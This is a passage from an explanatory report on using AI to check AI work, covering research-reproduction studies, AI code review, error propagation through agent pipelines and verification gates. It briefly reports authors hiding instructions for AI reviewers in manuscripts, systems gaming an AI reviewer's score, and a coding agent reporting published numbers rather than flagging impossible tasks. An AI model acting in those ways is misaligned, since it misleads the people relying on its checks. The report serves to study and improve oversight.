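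A published answer can mislead a checker in the same way. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Without the original paper, Claude Code, an AI coding agent, recognised this every time in three runs. When it was given the paper, its success rate fell to 63.3%, because it tended to report the published number instead. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the lesson is easy to apply. A checker should receive the claim and the source, and judge the claim before it sees anyone else's verdict.

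### People and AI checking published research

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised comparison of people and AI as checkers. They divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours with a published social science paper, its data and its code. Human-only teams could not use AI, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not supposed to read the paper, data or code themselves.

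| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

To reproduce a result, a team had to run the paper's original code on its original data and get the published numbers. Brodeur and colleagues had already reproduced the results themselves, so a failure meant that the team could not get the code to work, not that the paper was wrong. Success did not show that the paper was right either, because some papers had coding errors that Brodeur and colleagues knew about, and a team could reproduce the results without noticing or correcting the errors.

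The error counts are therefore a better measure of verification. Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference, although both groups reproduced results about equally well. The difference in minor errors could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't show why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have focused more on ChatGPT than on the paper, or relied on it to identify what mattered.

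The 37% is out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o through a chat window between February and November 2024. Alizadeh and colleagues report that Claude Code, running the Claude Opus 4.6 model without human help, reproduced 93.4% of 221 tasks, and every task in 78.0% of 54 papers. OpenAI's Codex, another coding agent, reproduced 62.1% of the tasks, and every task in 35.8% of the papers. These rates are not directly comparable with the 37% because, apart from the ten impossible tasks, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out identical in three manual runs.

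People also work faster with newer agents. In a small randomised trial with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that an agent roughly halved the time people needed to reproduce results. The true gain was probably larger, since a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit before the work was finished.

Neither of these newer studies repeated the search for major errors, so it is unclear whether people would still find fewer of them with AI assistance. An office also could not use the agents' own confidence to decide which results a person should recheck. In one of Nadgir and colleagues' tests, the agents succeeded 93% of the time but their average stated confidence was 32%, and it was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

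### Whether human code review should end

Software developers have some of the strongest machine checks in everyday use, and they disagree about whether people still need to review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes both sides. StrongDM, a company that builds software with AI agents, says that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The Debian project and OWASP, which publishes security guidance, require human review of every change.

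The argument for ending human review is strongest for a small change that is covered by good tests and easy to undo. Tests run on every change, including the dull ones. A reviewer who approves without reading adds delay but catches nothing. Programmers have already stopped reading the machine code that compilers produce, because they trust the compilers.

That comparison is limited because a compiler follows a published definition of the programming language, whereas a coding agent has to interpret a request in ordinary English. If the agent misunderstands the request and also writes the tests, the tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding, and the code will pass. Tests also cover only the cases somebody thought of. A developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written change that fixed the reported fault but would have broken how people view their mail about 99% of the time.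 The team noticed only after the change had entered the main code.

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Their results give each side some support. Of the developers asked about changes in their reviewing, 71% said it had shifted towards design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said AI review made this shift possible by dealing with minor faults first. Among developers who had used AI for review, 78% thought it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse.

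Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who did not, perhaps because people with too much to review are more likely to turn to AI. More developers agreed than disagreed that authors had become less able to explain or justify their changes (49% to 26%). If the author does not understand a change and nobody else reads it, no one can answer for it. These findings are self-reported and come from one company, where about 9% of the developers invited took part.

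At the company where AI review overtook human review, a growing share of changes went in with no human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in public projects on GitHub. The share of AI-written changes merged there without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. But in 40.1% of cases, the only person who examined an AI-written change was the developer who had asked for it. The comparison with human-written changes can reverse depending on whether that counts as independent review.

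Much of the dispute comes from confusing accountability for a change with reading it. A person can be accountable for a change without reading every line if they have decided what the tests must cover, can stop the release and will deal with the consequences. Someone who has to approve 50 changes a day is nominally accountable but has no time to find reasons to reject them. A sensible rule would let tests replace reading when someone other than the coding agent has decided what the tests must cover and a failure would be quick to notice and easy to undo. Changes to payments, access rights or stored data would seldom qualify.

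### Whether checking always leads back to a person

Using one machine to check another raises the question of what checks the checker, and adding a third machine raises the same question again. Farach and colleagues (2026), in *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, describe research pipelines with no person in them as deferring human verification. This suggests that delegated checking always requires a human eventually.

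The claim is false as a description of what happens. Some companies release code that no person has read and no one will check later, so the first person to find an error may be a customer.

Checking can also be sound without a person reviewing every item. If reviewers test an AI judge on a random sample of the reports it has passed, the judge can keep checking all 1,000 a week while the human workload stays about the same. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find the mistakes they share.

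Kohli cites a mathematical result by Dorner and others (2025) that shows the limit of this saving. If an AI judge is no more capable than the system whose accuracy it helps estimate, no statistical correction can cut the number of human-checked examples needed by more than half. An office that would otherwise need 150 hand-checked reports would still need at least 75 with the judge.

The claim is most convincing when it concerns the standard of correctness. Somebody has to decide what a program is for, what a theorem should say and which errors matter, and machines can then apply those decisions many times. But people make mistakes in these decisions, as the 15 faulty tasks in CORE-Bench Hard show. Nadgir and colleagues found the faulty tasks by having language models flag suspicious entries in the agents' logs and then reading logs themselves. Machines can therefore help check the standard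 people set, although a person still has to decide what the right answer should have been.

People also have to retest an AI reviewer when the work it checks changes. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 230 publications and institutional records on AI in scholarly publishing, concludes that a fixed test can overstate how reliable an AI reviewer will be once authors learn to adapt to it. Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, and in experiments, authors' systems have used repeated feedback from an AI reviewer to raise a paper's score without improving its evidence. An AI judge that caught 80% of the errors in a sample last year may catch far fewer now if the systems it checks have since been adjusted to pass it.

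## Calculating how errors travel through a chain of machines

When one AI system builds on another's output, it may correct an error, pass it on or turn it into several more. An organisation that runs a pipeline of such systems needs to estimate how many errors reach the end. The simplest estimate assumes that any error ruins the final result. A more realistic one counts the errors that each stage removes, passes on and adds.

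### If every error is fatal

Suppose a chain has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and nothing corrects a mistake. The whole chain is then right with probability p × p × … × p, or pⁿ.

| Each step is right | 20 steps are all right | 100 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that is right 99 times in 100 on single steps would therefore fail on most tasks of 100 steps.

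This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that any error spoils the result, and that no later step corrects an error. None of these assumptions holds in real systems. For example, many errors are harmless. If only one error in four affects the result, a 1% error rate per step is effectively 0.25%, and 100 steps give the right result 78% of the time instead of 37%.

Errors also come in clusters, because one badly scanned document can cause several misreadings in the same report. In 1,000 runs of 20 steps, an error rate of 1% per step means 200 errors. If the errors fall independently, about 182 runs contain at least one. If they come five to a run, only 40 runs contain any, and 96% of runs are free of errors instead of 82%.

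The remaining assumption, that nothing repairs an error, matters most in a pipeline, because each stage rewrites what it receives.

### Counting errors from stage to stage

Given a stage's gain (errors passed on per error received), the average number of errors per document after the stage is

errors after the stage = gain × errors received + new errors

Suppose every stage adds 0.02 new errors per document, or one in every 50 documents, and the first stage starts from a sound source. After two stages, the average is 0.02 × gain + 0.02. After n stages, it is

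0.02 × (1 + gain + gain² + … + gainⁿ⁻¹)

| Gain | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | After 20 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 3.73 |

If the gain is below 1, the average settles at new errors ÷ (1 − gain). With a gain of 0.5 and 0.02 new errors per stage, it settles at 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04, where each stage removes as many errors as it adds. With a gain of 1, the average rises by the same amount at each stage, and with a gain above 1 it rises by more each time.

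The gain also determines where the remaining errors come from. After ten stages with a gain of 0.5, 88% of them originated in the last three stages. With a gain of 1.2, half originated in the first three.

If each of the 40 faulty reports among the office's 1,000 has one serious error, the average is 0.04 per report. A program that summarises the reports with a gain of 0.5, and adds 0.02 new errors per summary, would pass on 20 errors and add 20. The total would still be 40, so counting the errors would not reveal that half of them were new. The summaries would contain those 20 new errors even if reviewers had found and corrected every error in the reports.

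Stages usually have different gains, and the gain of a whole chain is the product of the gains of its stages. In a pipeline for company accounts, a misread revenue figure may also produce a wrong growth rate and a wrong profit margin. One error has then become three, so the calculating stage has a gain of 3 for that error. If the writing stage then uses only a third of the figures, without correcting any, its gain is 1/3 and the chain's gain is 1.

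These averages do not show how many documents are faulty. An average of 0.52 errors could mean one error in about half the documents or ten errors in about a twentieth of them. A misspelt name also counts as much as a wrong debt. An organisation should therefore either count only serious errors or measure the gain separately for each type of error.

### Measuring the gain with planted errors

An organisation can measure a stage's gain by giving it known errors:

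1. Take 100 documents that reviewers have verified, copy them, and plant one error in each copy.
2. Run the originals and the copies through the stage with the same settings.
3. Count the errors in both sets of outputs, including new errors that follow from the planted ones.
4. Subtract the count for the originals from the count for the copies, and divide by the number of errors planted.

If the outputs contain 2 errors for the originals and 72 for the copies, and 100 errors were planted, the gain is (72 − 2) ÷ 100 = 0.7. If each planted error either survives once or disappears, chance alone gives this estimate a range of about 0.6 to 0.8. Someone who notices only 80% of the errors would measure a gain of 0.56. The copies must stay out of normal use, or customers will receive false figures.

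In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate version of this test, called REPA. They ran the same question with and without a planted error, and had a language model score how far each agent's input and output changed. From these scores they estimated how strongly each agent responds to a changed input, then combined the estimates along every route through the system to predict the change in the final answer. In a simple chain with one type of error, this amounts to multiplying the gains. Because the method compares two runs, it measures only the effect of the planted error and excludes new ones.

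The researchers tested six ways of organising agents, including a sequence, a debate and a vote, on questions that require facts from several documents. The agents used three Qwen models, with 9 billion, 14 billion and 122 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.84, where 1 means the method ranked every condition correctly. A formula that linked the planted error directly to the final answer averaged 0.47.

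REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct formula. Across ten subject areas, its rank correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. It is therefore better suited to identifying the most fragile arrangement than to forecasting the number of faulty answers.

The method also helped to trace faults. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, REPA identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for a method that looked for the largest local change. They used about 100 records per agent, because estimates from only five records varied four to five times as widely.

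### What a 17-fold amplification means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported much larger figures, with errors amplified 17.2 times by agents that work independently and 4.4 times by agents under a central coordinator. A later version of the paper keeps these figures but makes clear that they measure something other than gain. If they were gains, a few stages would fill any document with errors.

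That version compares a single agent with four kinds of team. It covers nine models, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and six sets of tasks, such as financial analysis, web research and software repair. The single agents and the teams had the same total reasoning budget. Kim, Gu and colleagues now call the 17.2 and 4.4 "trace-level" amplification, meaning the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, as estimated from the amount of text in the agents' logs. They separately define task-level amplification as a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3.

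The failure ratios in this table follow from the average success rates.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Failures compared with one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined together | 37.0% | 1.18 times | 17.2 times |
| Agents that debate with each other | 47.7% | 0.98 times | 7.8 times |
| Coordinator plus direct exchanges | 45.2% | 1.03 times | 5.1 times |
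| Central coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 times | 4.4 times |

Failures could not have risen 17-fold, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks. A team that failed on every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If n agents each do a separate part of a job, their errors are independent, and one surviving error spoils the result, then the team is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent.

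The trace-level figure is also a poor guide to performance. It was higher for the debating agents than for the agents under a coordinator, yet the debating agents completed slightly more tasks. After adjusting for other features of the teams, Kim, Gu and colleagues found no significant relationship between trace-level amplification and success. This definition of amplification fits the independent agents especially badly, since they exchange no messages and had no recorded coordination failures.

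In the paper's tests, teams in which agents checked each other's work or a coordinator checked it made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent agents made 4.6% more. The benefit of a central coordinator depended heavily on the task. It raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1% on financial analysis, where agents could research different questions in parallel, but lowered it from 56.8% to 28.2% on a planning game in which each move depends on the last.

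### How one false claim spreads through a group

Gain describes a chain in which each stage acts once. But agents in a group may read each other's messages over several rounds, so each has repeated chances to pick up the same error. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in such groups and tracked how many agents adopted it. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

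Their model resembles models of infectious disease. In each round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ (delta). An agent that does not hold the claim adopts it with probability β (beta) from each claim-holding agent it reads. They estimated both probabilities from the observed spread.

| Arrangement | β | δ | Agents holding the claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central hub | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
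| Chain of layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layers with exchanges inside each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Decentralised network | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The decentralised network had by far the lowest chance of adoption per message, yet the claim reached almost every agent. Repeated exposure explains much of this. An agent that reads one believer in each of five rounds has a 10% chance (0.63⁵) of never adopting the claim, and agents in a network usually read several others. Agents also hardly ever dropped the claim once they had adopted it, as the low values of δ indicate.

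A newly planted claim starts to multiply if β × ρ(A) is greater than δ, where ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. (It is the largest eigenvalue of the table of who reads whom, and is unrelated to the correlation ρ between two checkers.) If five agents all read each other, ρ(A) is 4. With the decentralised network's values, β × ρ(A) is 0.37 × 4 = 1.48, which is about 60 times δ. In a chain where messages only go forward, ρ(A) is 0, so the test predicts no multiplication. The claim can still reach the last agent, because each stage may pass it to the next. An organisation that runs a one-way pipeline should therefore measure the gain instead of relying on this test.

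The loss of accuracy also depends on how many agents receive the error at the start. Yu and colleagues gave a planted factual error either to a single agent or to every agent that read the shared input. Average accuracy over the six arrangements fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received it and by 16 to 27 when all did. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy in a fully connected group fell from 38% to 8%. A plausible reason is that an agent with the correct information can contradict one with the error, but if all the agents have the same wrong document, none has grounds to disagree. A wrong figure in a shared database is therefore likely to do more damage than the same figure in one agent's notes.

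### When later agents correct the work

Later agents also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues had chains of two or three agents answer questions on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and blockchain. They ran each chain length 250 times. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and each one saw the question and all the earlier answers. An automatic score for unsupported or false content fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the third, a ratio of 0.644.

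Their equation for the score has the same form as the gain model, with one part inherited from the previous agent and another from the question. A ratio of 0.644 over two hand-offs is about 0.80 per hand-off. Since each agent may also have added errors, the gain on this measure was probably lower than 0.80.

It is less clear how much of this improvement came from correction. The score averages over all the claims in an answer, so an agent can lower it by adding true statements without removing false ones. The score also differs from the share of claims that are false, since it started at 0.422 when factual accuracy was 0.789. Accuracy then fell to 0.769 while the score improved. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which repeated refinement removes unsupported content but also loses some facts.

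The subjects also helped. Photosynthesis appears many times in a language model's training data, so the model can recognise a mistake about it without a source, but it cannot do the same for the rent of a warehouse in Leeds. *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) calls this condition re-derivability. A stage that receives a wrong figure has a chance of repairing it only if it can work out the right answer again.

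Agents also recover from errors that nobody planted. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) examined business spreadsheet tasks in which agents had run into at least one error. On financial modeling tasks of this kind, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one error in 50% and delivered a fully correct result in 45%. If every error ruined the final result, the 45% would be zero. MiniMax M2.5, another language model, fixed at least one error in 47% of its tasks but delivered a correct result in only 9%, so fixing one error is weak evidence that the rest of the work is correct.

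Some of those errors were crashes, which produce an error message and so are easier to notice than silent errors. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six agents that operate a computer through its screen, and had each one take over its own failed work some steps after the original mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the error in at most 44% of runs, and the other five always did so in less than 33%. Agents succeeded in 15.6% of the runs where they recognised the error, hardly more than the 12.2% success rate where they did not.

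An agent's ability at the task did not predict how well it recognised its own errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks from a clean start with three attempts at each, but recognised only 7.8% to 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. The much weaker OpenCUA-72B solved 5.1% of tasks and recognised 14.1% to 26.1% of its errors. These results probably understate how often agents correct themselves, because a test built from failed runs leaves out mistakes that an agent noticed and fixed in time.

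Repairs also do not always last, and they can take many calls to the agent. In *SecondChance* (2026), agents with the help of a plan corrected an error in 168 runs, but later undid the correction in 18 of them. On the tasks known to have a fix, GPT-6.1-sol needed 21 calls to the agent for each complete recovery, including those in failed attempts. Llama-3.3-70B needed 415, because most of its attempts failed. For an organisation with a weaker model, starting again from the last verified stage may take fewer calls than having the agent repair its own work.

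### Voting on every step

Long chains can also be reliable if something corrects each step before the next one begins. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The system gave each agent a single move and only the information needed for it, and applied error correction along the way. It completed the puzzle without a mistake.

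The arithmetic of voting explains how this is possible. Suppose three agents attempt every step, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With three votes per step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.03%, and the chance that 100 steps are all right rises from 37% to 97%. A million steps would still contain about 300 errors. Nine votes per step would reduce the expected number to about 0.01.

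Shared mistakes quickly reduce this benefit, as they do with any second checker. If all three agents share half of their errors, the majority is still wrong on about 0.5% of steps, and all 100 steps are right only 60% of the time.

The puzzle also suits this approach unusually well. Every position has one best next move, so a program can compare the agents' answers exactly, and the rules are fixed and complete. Some pipeline tasks come close to these conditions, such as extracting a figure from a filing or assigning an invoice to an account. But a paragraph interpreting those figures may have ten acceptable versions, and a program counting votes cannot easily distinguish a different wording from a different claim. Voting on each step also does nothing about an error in the instructions that every agent receives.

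### From planted errors to real ones

Much of this evidence comes from planted errors, because researchers can follow an error only if they know where it started. Planted errors could make a pipeline look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A language model's own mistakes are plausible by its own standards, so a similar model at the next stage may be less likely to flag them than a figure that a researcher has changed at random. The low recognition rates in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* are consistent with this. However, researchers tend to plant errors that affect the answer, whereas many real errors are harmless. *ParaRecover* (2026), a test of error recovery, uses both real failed runs, to reflect what goes wrong in practice, and planted errors, to cover more types and harder cases.

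The choice of models also limits what the experiments can show. Even without a planted error, the 14-billion-parameter model in the study by Yu and colleagues answered well under half the questions correctly in some arrangements, and few organisations would use such a system for serious work. Stronger models make fewer new errors, and the spreadsheet results suggest that some are much better at finishing a task after a mistake. But a lower rate of new errors does not guarantee a lower gain. The 122-billion-parameter model was the most accurate in every arrangement, yet its accuracy fell by 21 to 33 percentage points when all its agents received the planted error.

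An organisation can therefore use published figures to decide what to look for, but it has to measure the gain of its own pipeline. It can also test whether its planted errors are realistic. When reviewers find real errors in the random sample of reports, they can run uncorrected copies through the next stage and count how many errors survive. Suppose that half the planted errors survive, but 16 out of 20 real ones do. Then the planted errors were probably too easy to notice, and the gain for real errors is nearer 0.8 than 0.5, although with only 20 errors it could be from about 0.6 to 0.9. If each stage adds 0.02 new errors per document, errors would settle at 0.10 per document with a gain of 0.8, compared with 0.04 with a gain of 0.5.

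## Placing checks and stops inside a pipeline

A gate takes time and sometimes stops good work, so an organisation has to decide which hand-offs need one. The main argument for an early gate is that each stage can turn an error into something harder to check.

Suppose a company's costs were £60 million last year and £63 million this year, and a program that extracts figures from the accounts reads this year's figure as £71 million. At that point, anyone can find the error by comparing one number with one page. The next program calculates that costs rose by 18%, when the true figure is 5%. To check the 18%, a reviewer has to find both years' costs and repeat the calculation. A third program writes that surging costs point to supply problems. That sentence contains no number to look up, and the accounts never mentioned supply problems. A fourth program checks the report for consistency and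 approves it, so the reader receives a conclusion that has apparently passed review.

### How detection falls from stage to stage

Singh and Pawar measured this decline in their four-agent pipeline for company accounts. They used 140 questions about real filings and planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output. They moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. Two checkers then examined the text after every stage. GPT-4o judged it without access to any source, and a program compared its numbers with reference values, including the correct answers.

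| Text checked after | AI judge without sources | Program with reference values | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Calculation | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writing | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Editing | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both checkers' performance dropped most when the pipeline used the extracted figures in calculations. It changed little at the editing stage, because the editing agent rewords the text but calculates nothing new.

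The rates are shares of all 346 errors, so part of the fall may come from figures that later agents left out. In a separate run with another model and no checks, about a third of the planted figures were gone from the text by the end of the writing stage. Singh and Pawar say the 23.7% of errors that neither checker found at the end survived undetected, but some of them may no longer have been in the report. They also give no false-alarm rate for the AI judge, which could have found more errors by flagging more of the text, including correct parts.

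### Gates at every hand-off

In their main experiment, Singh and Pawar ran the pipeline in three ways, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. The first had no checks. In the second, a program compared figures with reference values after the last agent finished. In the third, the same program ran at each of the three hand-offs, where it marked wrong figures and gave the next agent replacements.

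| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each hand-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Errors replaced by the right figure | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates flagged 266 errors, with only one false alarm. In 87 of those cases, the wrong figure disappeared but the next agent did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality score. The score measures internal consistency, not whether the figures are true. Its fall of 0.23 from the unchecked run may be noise, because it differed by 0.28 between the first two runs even though the end check could not change the reports.

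The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar treat the remainders as chances of escape and multiply them:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%

The measured survival rate was 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to figures that the gates failed to match after an agent had rounded or reformatted them.

A more basic problem with multiplying the rates is that each is a share of all 346 errors, not of the errors that had passed the earlier gates, and the gates often flagged the same errors. Together they flagged 76.9%, so 23.1% passed all three, more than twice the predicted 10.6%. The later gates found only about 6% of the errors that the first one missed. Fewer than 23.1% survived, probably because some unflagged figures dropped out of the text, as also happened without any checks.

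The same overlap makes the third gate look weaker than it was. By then, most of the planted figures had already gone.

| Gate before | Planted figures still in the text | Flagged, as a share of all | Flagged, as a share of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Writing | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Editing | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the gates flagged only figures still in the text. It suggests that the second gate worked almost as well as the first, and that it often repeated corrections the calculating agent had not followed. Singh and Pawar recommend paying for the first gate before the others, which is sensible. But they did not run the pipeline with the first gate alone, so the experiment does not show how many errors would have survived without the other two.

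### Whether timing matters more than method

Singh and Pawar conclude that when an organisation verifies matters more than how it verifies or whether it does so at all. Their results support early checks but not this ranking.

The end check could detect errors but could not correct a report or hold it back. Its 58.4% is therefore the result of a second run without an effective check, and does not measure how many errors a check at the end can find. In the earlier experiment, the program with reference values found 67.1% of errors after the last stage. If every finding had stopped a report, at most about a third of the errors would have reached a reader. The gates would still have done better, but by roughly 17 percentage points instead of 42.

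The choice of model also made a large difference. Singh and Pawar had five language models look for the errors straight after extraction, and detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. This 36-point gap is larger than GPT-4o's 21-point drop between the first stage and the last.

The test was also unusually easy for the gates. They had reference values, whereas in normal work a program has to find the right line in the right filing. Errors in money amounts were at least 15%, and Singh and Pawar expect gates to miss more of the errors smaller than 5%. In practice, a misreading may also be a real figure from the wrong year, which would pass a simple search of the filing. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash, small models that newer ones have since surpassed. Better agents might make fewer errors and follow corrections more reliably, but a sentence would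 still be no easier to check than the figure behind it.

The results are good reason to compare figures with their sources before another program uses them in calculations, and to make every check able to stop the item.

### Sending the evidence along with the text

A later gate can check more if each claim arrives with its provenance, so the extracting program could pass on a structured record instead of a paragraph.

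| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | £63 million |
| Meaning | Total costs, year to March 2026 |
| Source | Annual accounts, page 41 |
| Status | Matched with the source by a program |
| Used in | Cost growth, profit margin |

A program can then recalculate the growth rate, and a reviewer who doubts the final sentence can trace it back to page 41. But someone has to define the fields, and a judgement such as "the management seems capable" does not fit easily into them. An AI system can also invent a page number, so a gate has to check the cited page itself. Singh and Pawar did not compare gates with structured hand-offs, and these hand-offs might prevent many of the errors their gates had to catch. Jamshidi and colleagues' study does not settle this either, because all its later agents saw the original question and every earlier answer.

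A status field keeps uncertainty attached to a claim as it moves between agents. Xie and colleagues built a system that splits each message between agents into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from confirmed ones, sends contradicted ones back with the conflicting evidence, and labels the rest uncertain. Uncertain claims may still be forwarded, but the system never adds them to the confirmed record without verification. In their tests, this kept a planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Verification relies partly on a language model, so the system can still confirm a wrong claim.

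Verifying every uncertain claim takes a lot of resources, so one of the system's settings verifies only those from agents that many others read. Errors planted in such agents spread further. In one arrangement with a supervising agent, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while the same error planted in a subordinate reached 9.7%. In another, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. If an organisation can add only one check to a system like these, it should check what the supervisor sends out.

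### What it costs to hold an item

A check that finds a mismatched figure can replace the figure, add a warning or hold the item. Replacing the figure is safe only if the check has the right value. If two sources conflict, choosing one is a guess, and the next stage will treat that guess as a fact. Holding the item avoids this, but every false alarm then stops correct work.

In *Maat*, Elina (2026) tested gates that compare each hand-off with written rules and stop the pipeline when an agent breaks one, for example when a pricing agent applies a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%. The tests used six simulated workflows, from insurance claims to hospital triage, with 6 to 15 agents each. The first version of the paper reported better results in all six, but Elina works for the company that develops the tool.

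She later withdrew that claim, because the scoring had counted some false alarms as successes. She read the records of all 94 stops and found that 45 had caught a planted error, 13 had caught a real one, and one was a justified request for help. The other 35 (37%) were false alarms that had stopped correct work. In the hospital workflow, 17 of 22 stops were false alarms. When she counted the false alarms as failed work, the gated pipelines scored below the ungated ones in four of the six workflows.

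The causes were ordinary faults in the gates. Eight stops happened because a gate treated a legitimately empty answer, such as no known allergies, as missing information. Elina has since corrected the faults and tested the corrections on saved outputs, but not in new runs. She advises starting a new set of rules in a mode that only records what it would have stopped. This delays no work, but real errors get through in the meantime.

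Her 37% is far higher than the one false alarm in 266 that Singh and Pawar found. Their gates had reference values and also received two or three planted errors per question, so nearly every alarm was likely to be real. If a gate catches 75% of the office's 40 faulty reports and wrongly stops 2% of the 960 sound ones, it will hold 30 faulty reports and about 19 sound ones, so 39% of its stops will be false alarms.

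A pipeline also needs a rule for what happens to an item that a check holds back. The system built by Xie and colleagues limits how many times an agent may resubmit a rejected claim, then drops the claim and continues, which prevents endless disputes between agents. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which agents repeatedly revise their views, and corrections that are too strong and arrive late can make the group unstable. Its experiments do not establish this for ordinary fact-checking.

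### Two gates and one approval in the office

Suppose the office's pipeline has four stages. One program extracts figures from source documents, a second drafts the 1,000 reports, a third summarises them, and a fourth updates records or places orders based on the summaries. Of the 40 serious errors in the reports, 24 are wrong figures from the extraction stage, and 16 are omissions or bad inferences from the drafting stage. As in the earlier example, the summarising program has a gain of 0.5 and adds 20 errors of its own. Without gates, 40 errors (0.5 × 40 + 20) reach the last stage.

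| Position | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Between extraction and drafting | A program matches every figure with its source document | Stops 18 of 24 wrong figures |
| Between summarising and action | A program matches every figure in the summary with the report | Stops 12 of the 20 new errors |
| Before any step that nobody can undo | A reviewer checks the summary against the sources for an hour | Finds 60% of the errors in these summaries |

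The first gate leaves 6 wrong figures, so the reports contain 22 errors. The summarising program passes on 11 of them and adds 20, and the second gate stops 12. That leaves 19 errors instead of 40. The second gate cannot catch the 11 inherited errors because the summary matches the faulty report. It could catch some of them if the summaries cited the source documents.

The pipeline has no gate between drafting and summarising because a matching program cannot detect most of the errors that arise in drafting. Reviewers have to look for those errors in the reports they select for a full check.

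If 60 summaries a week lead to an irreversible step, such as signing a lease, approving them takes 60 of the reviewers' 150 hours. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the two gates hold about 70 items a week, which take another 35 hours at half an hour each. That leaves 55 hours for full checks of other reports. If errors are spread evenly, only about one of the 19 errors will be in the 60 summaries, so the approvals hardly change the number of errors. The approvals are worth the time because an error in one of these summaries could do far more harm than one in a background note.

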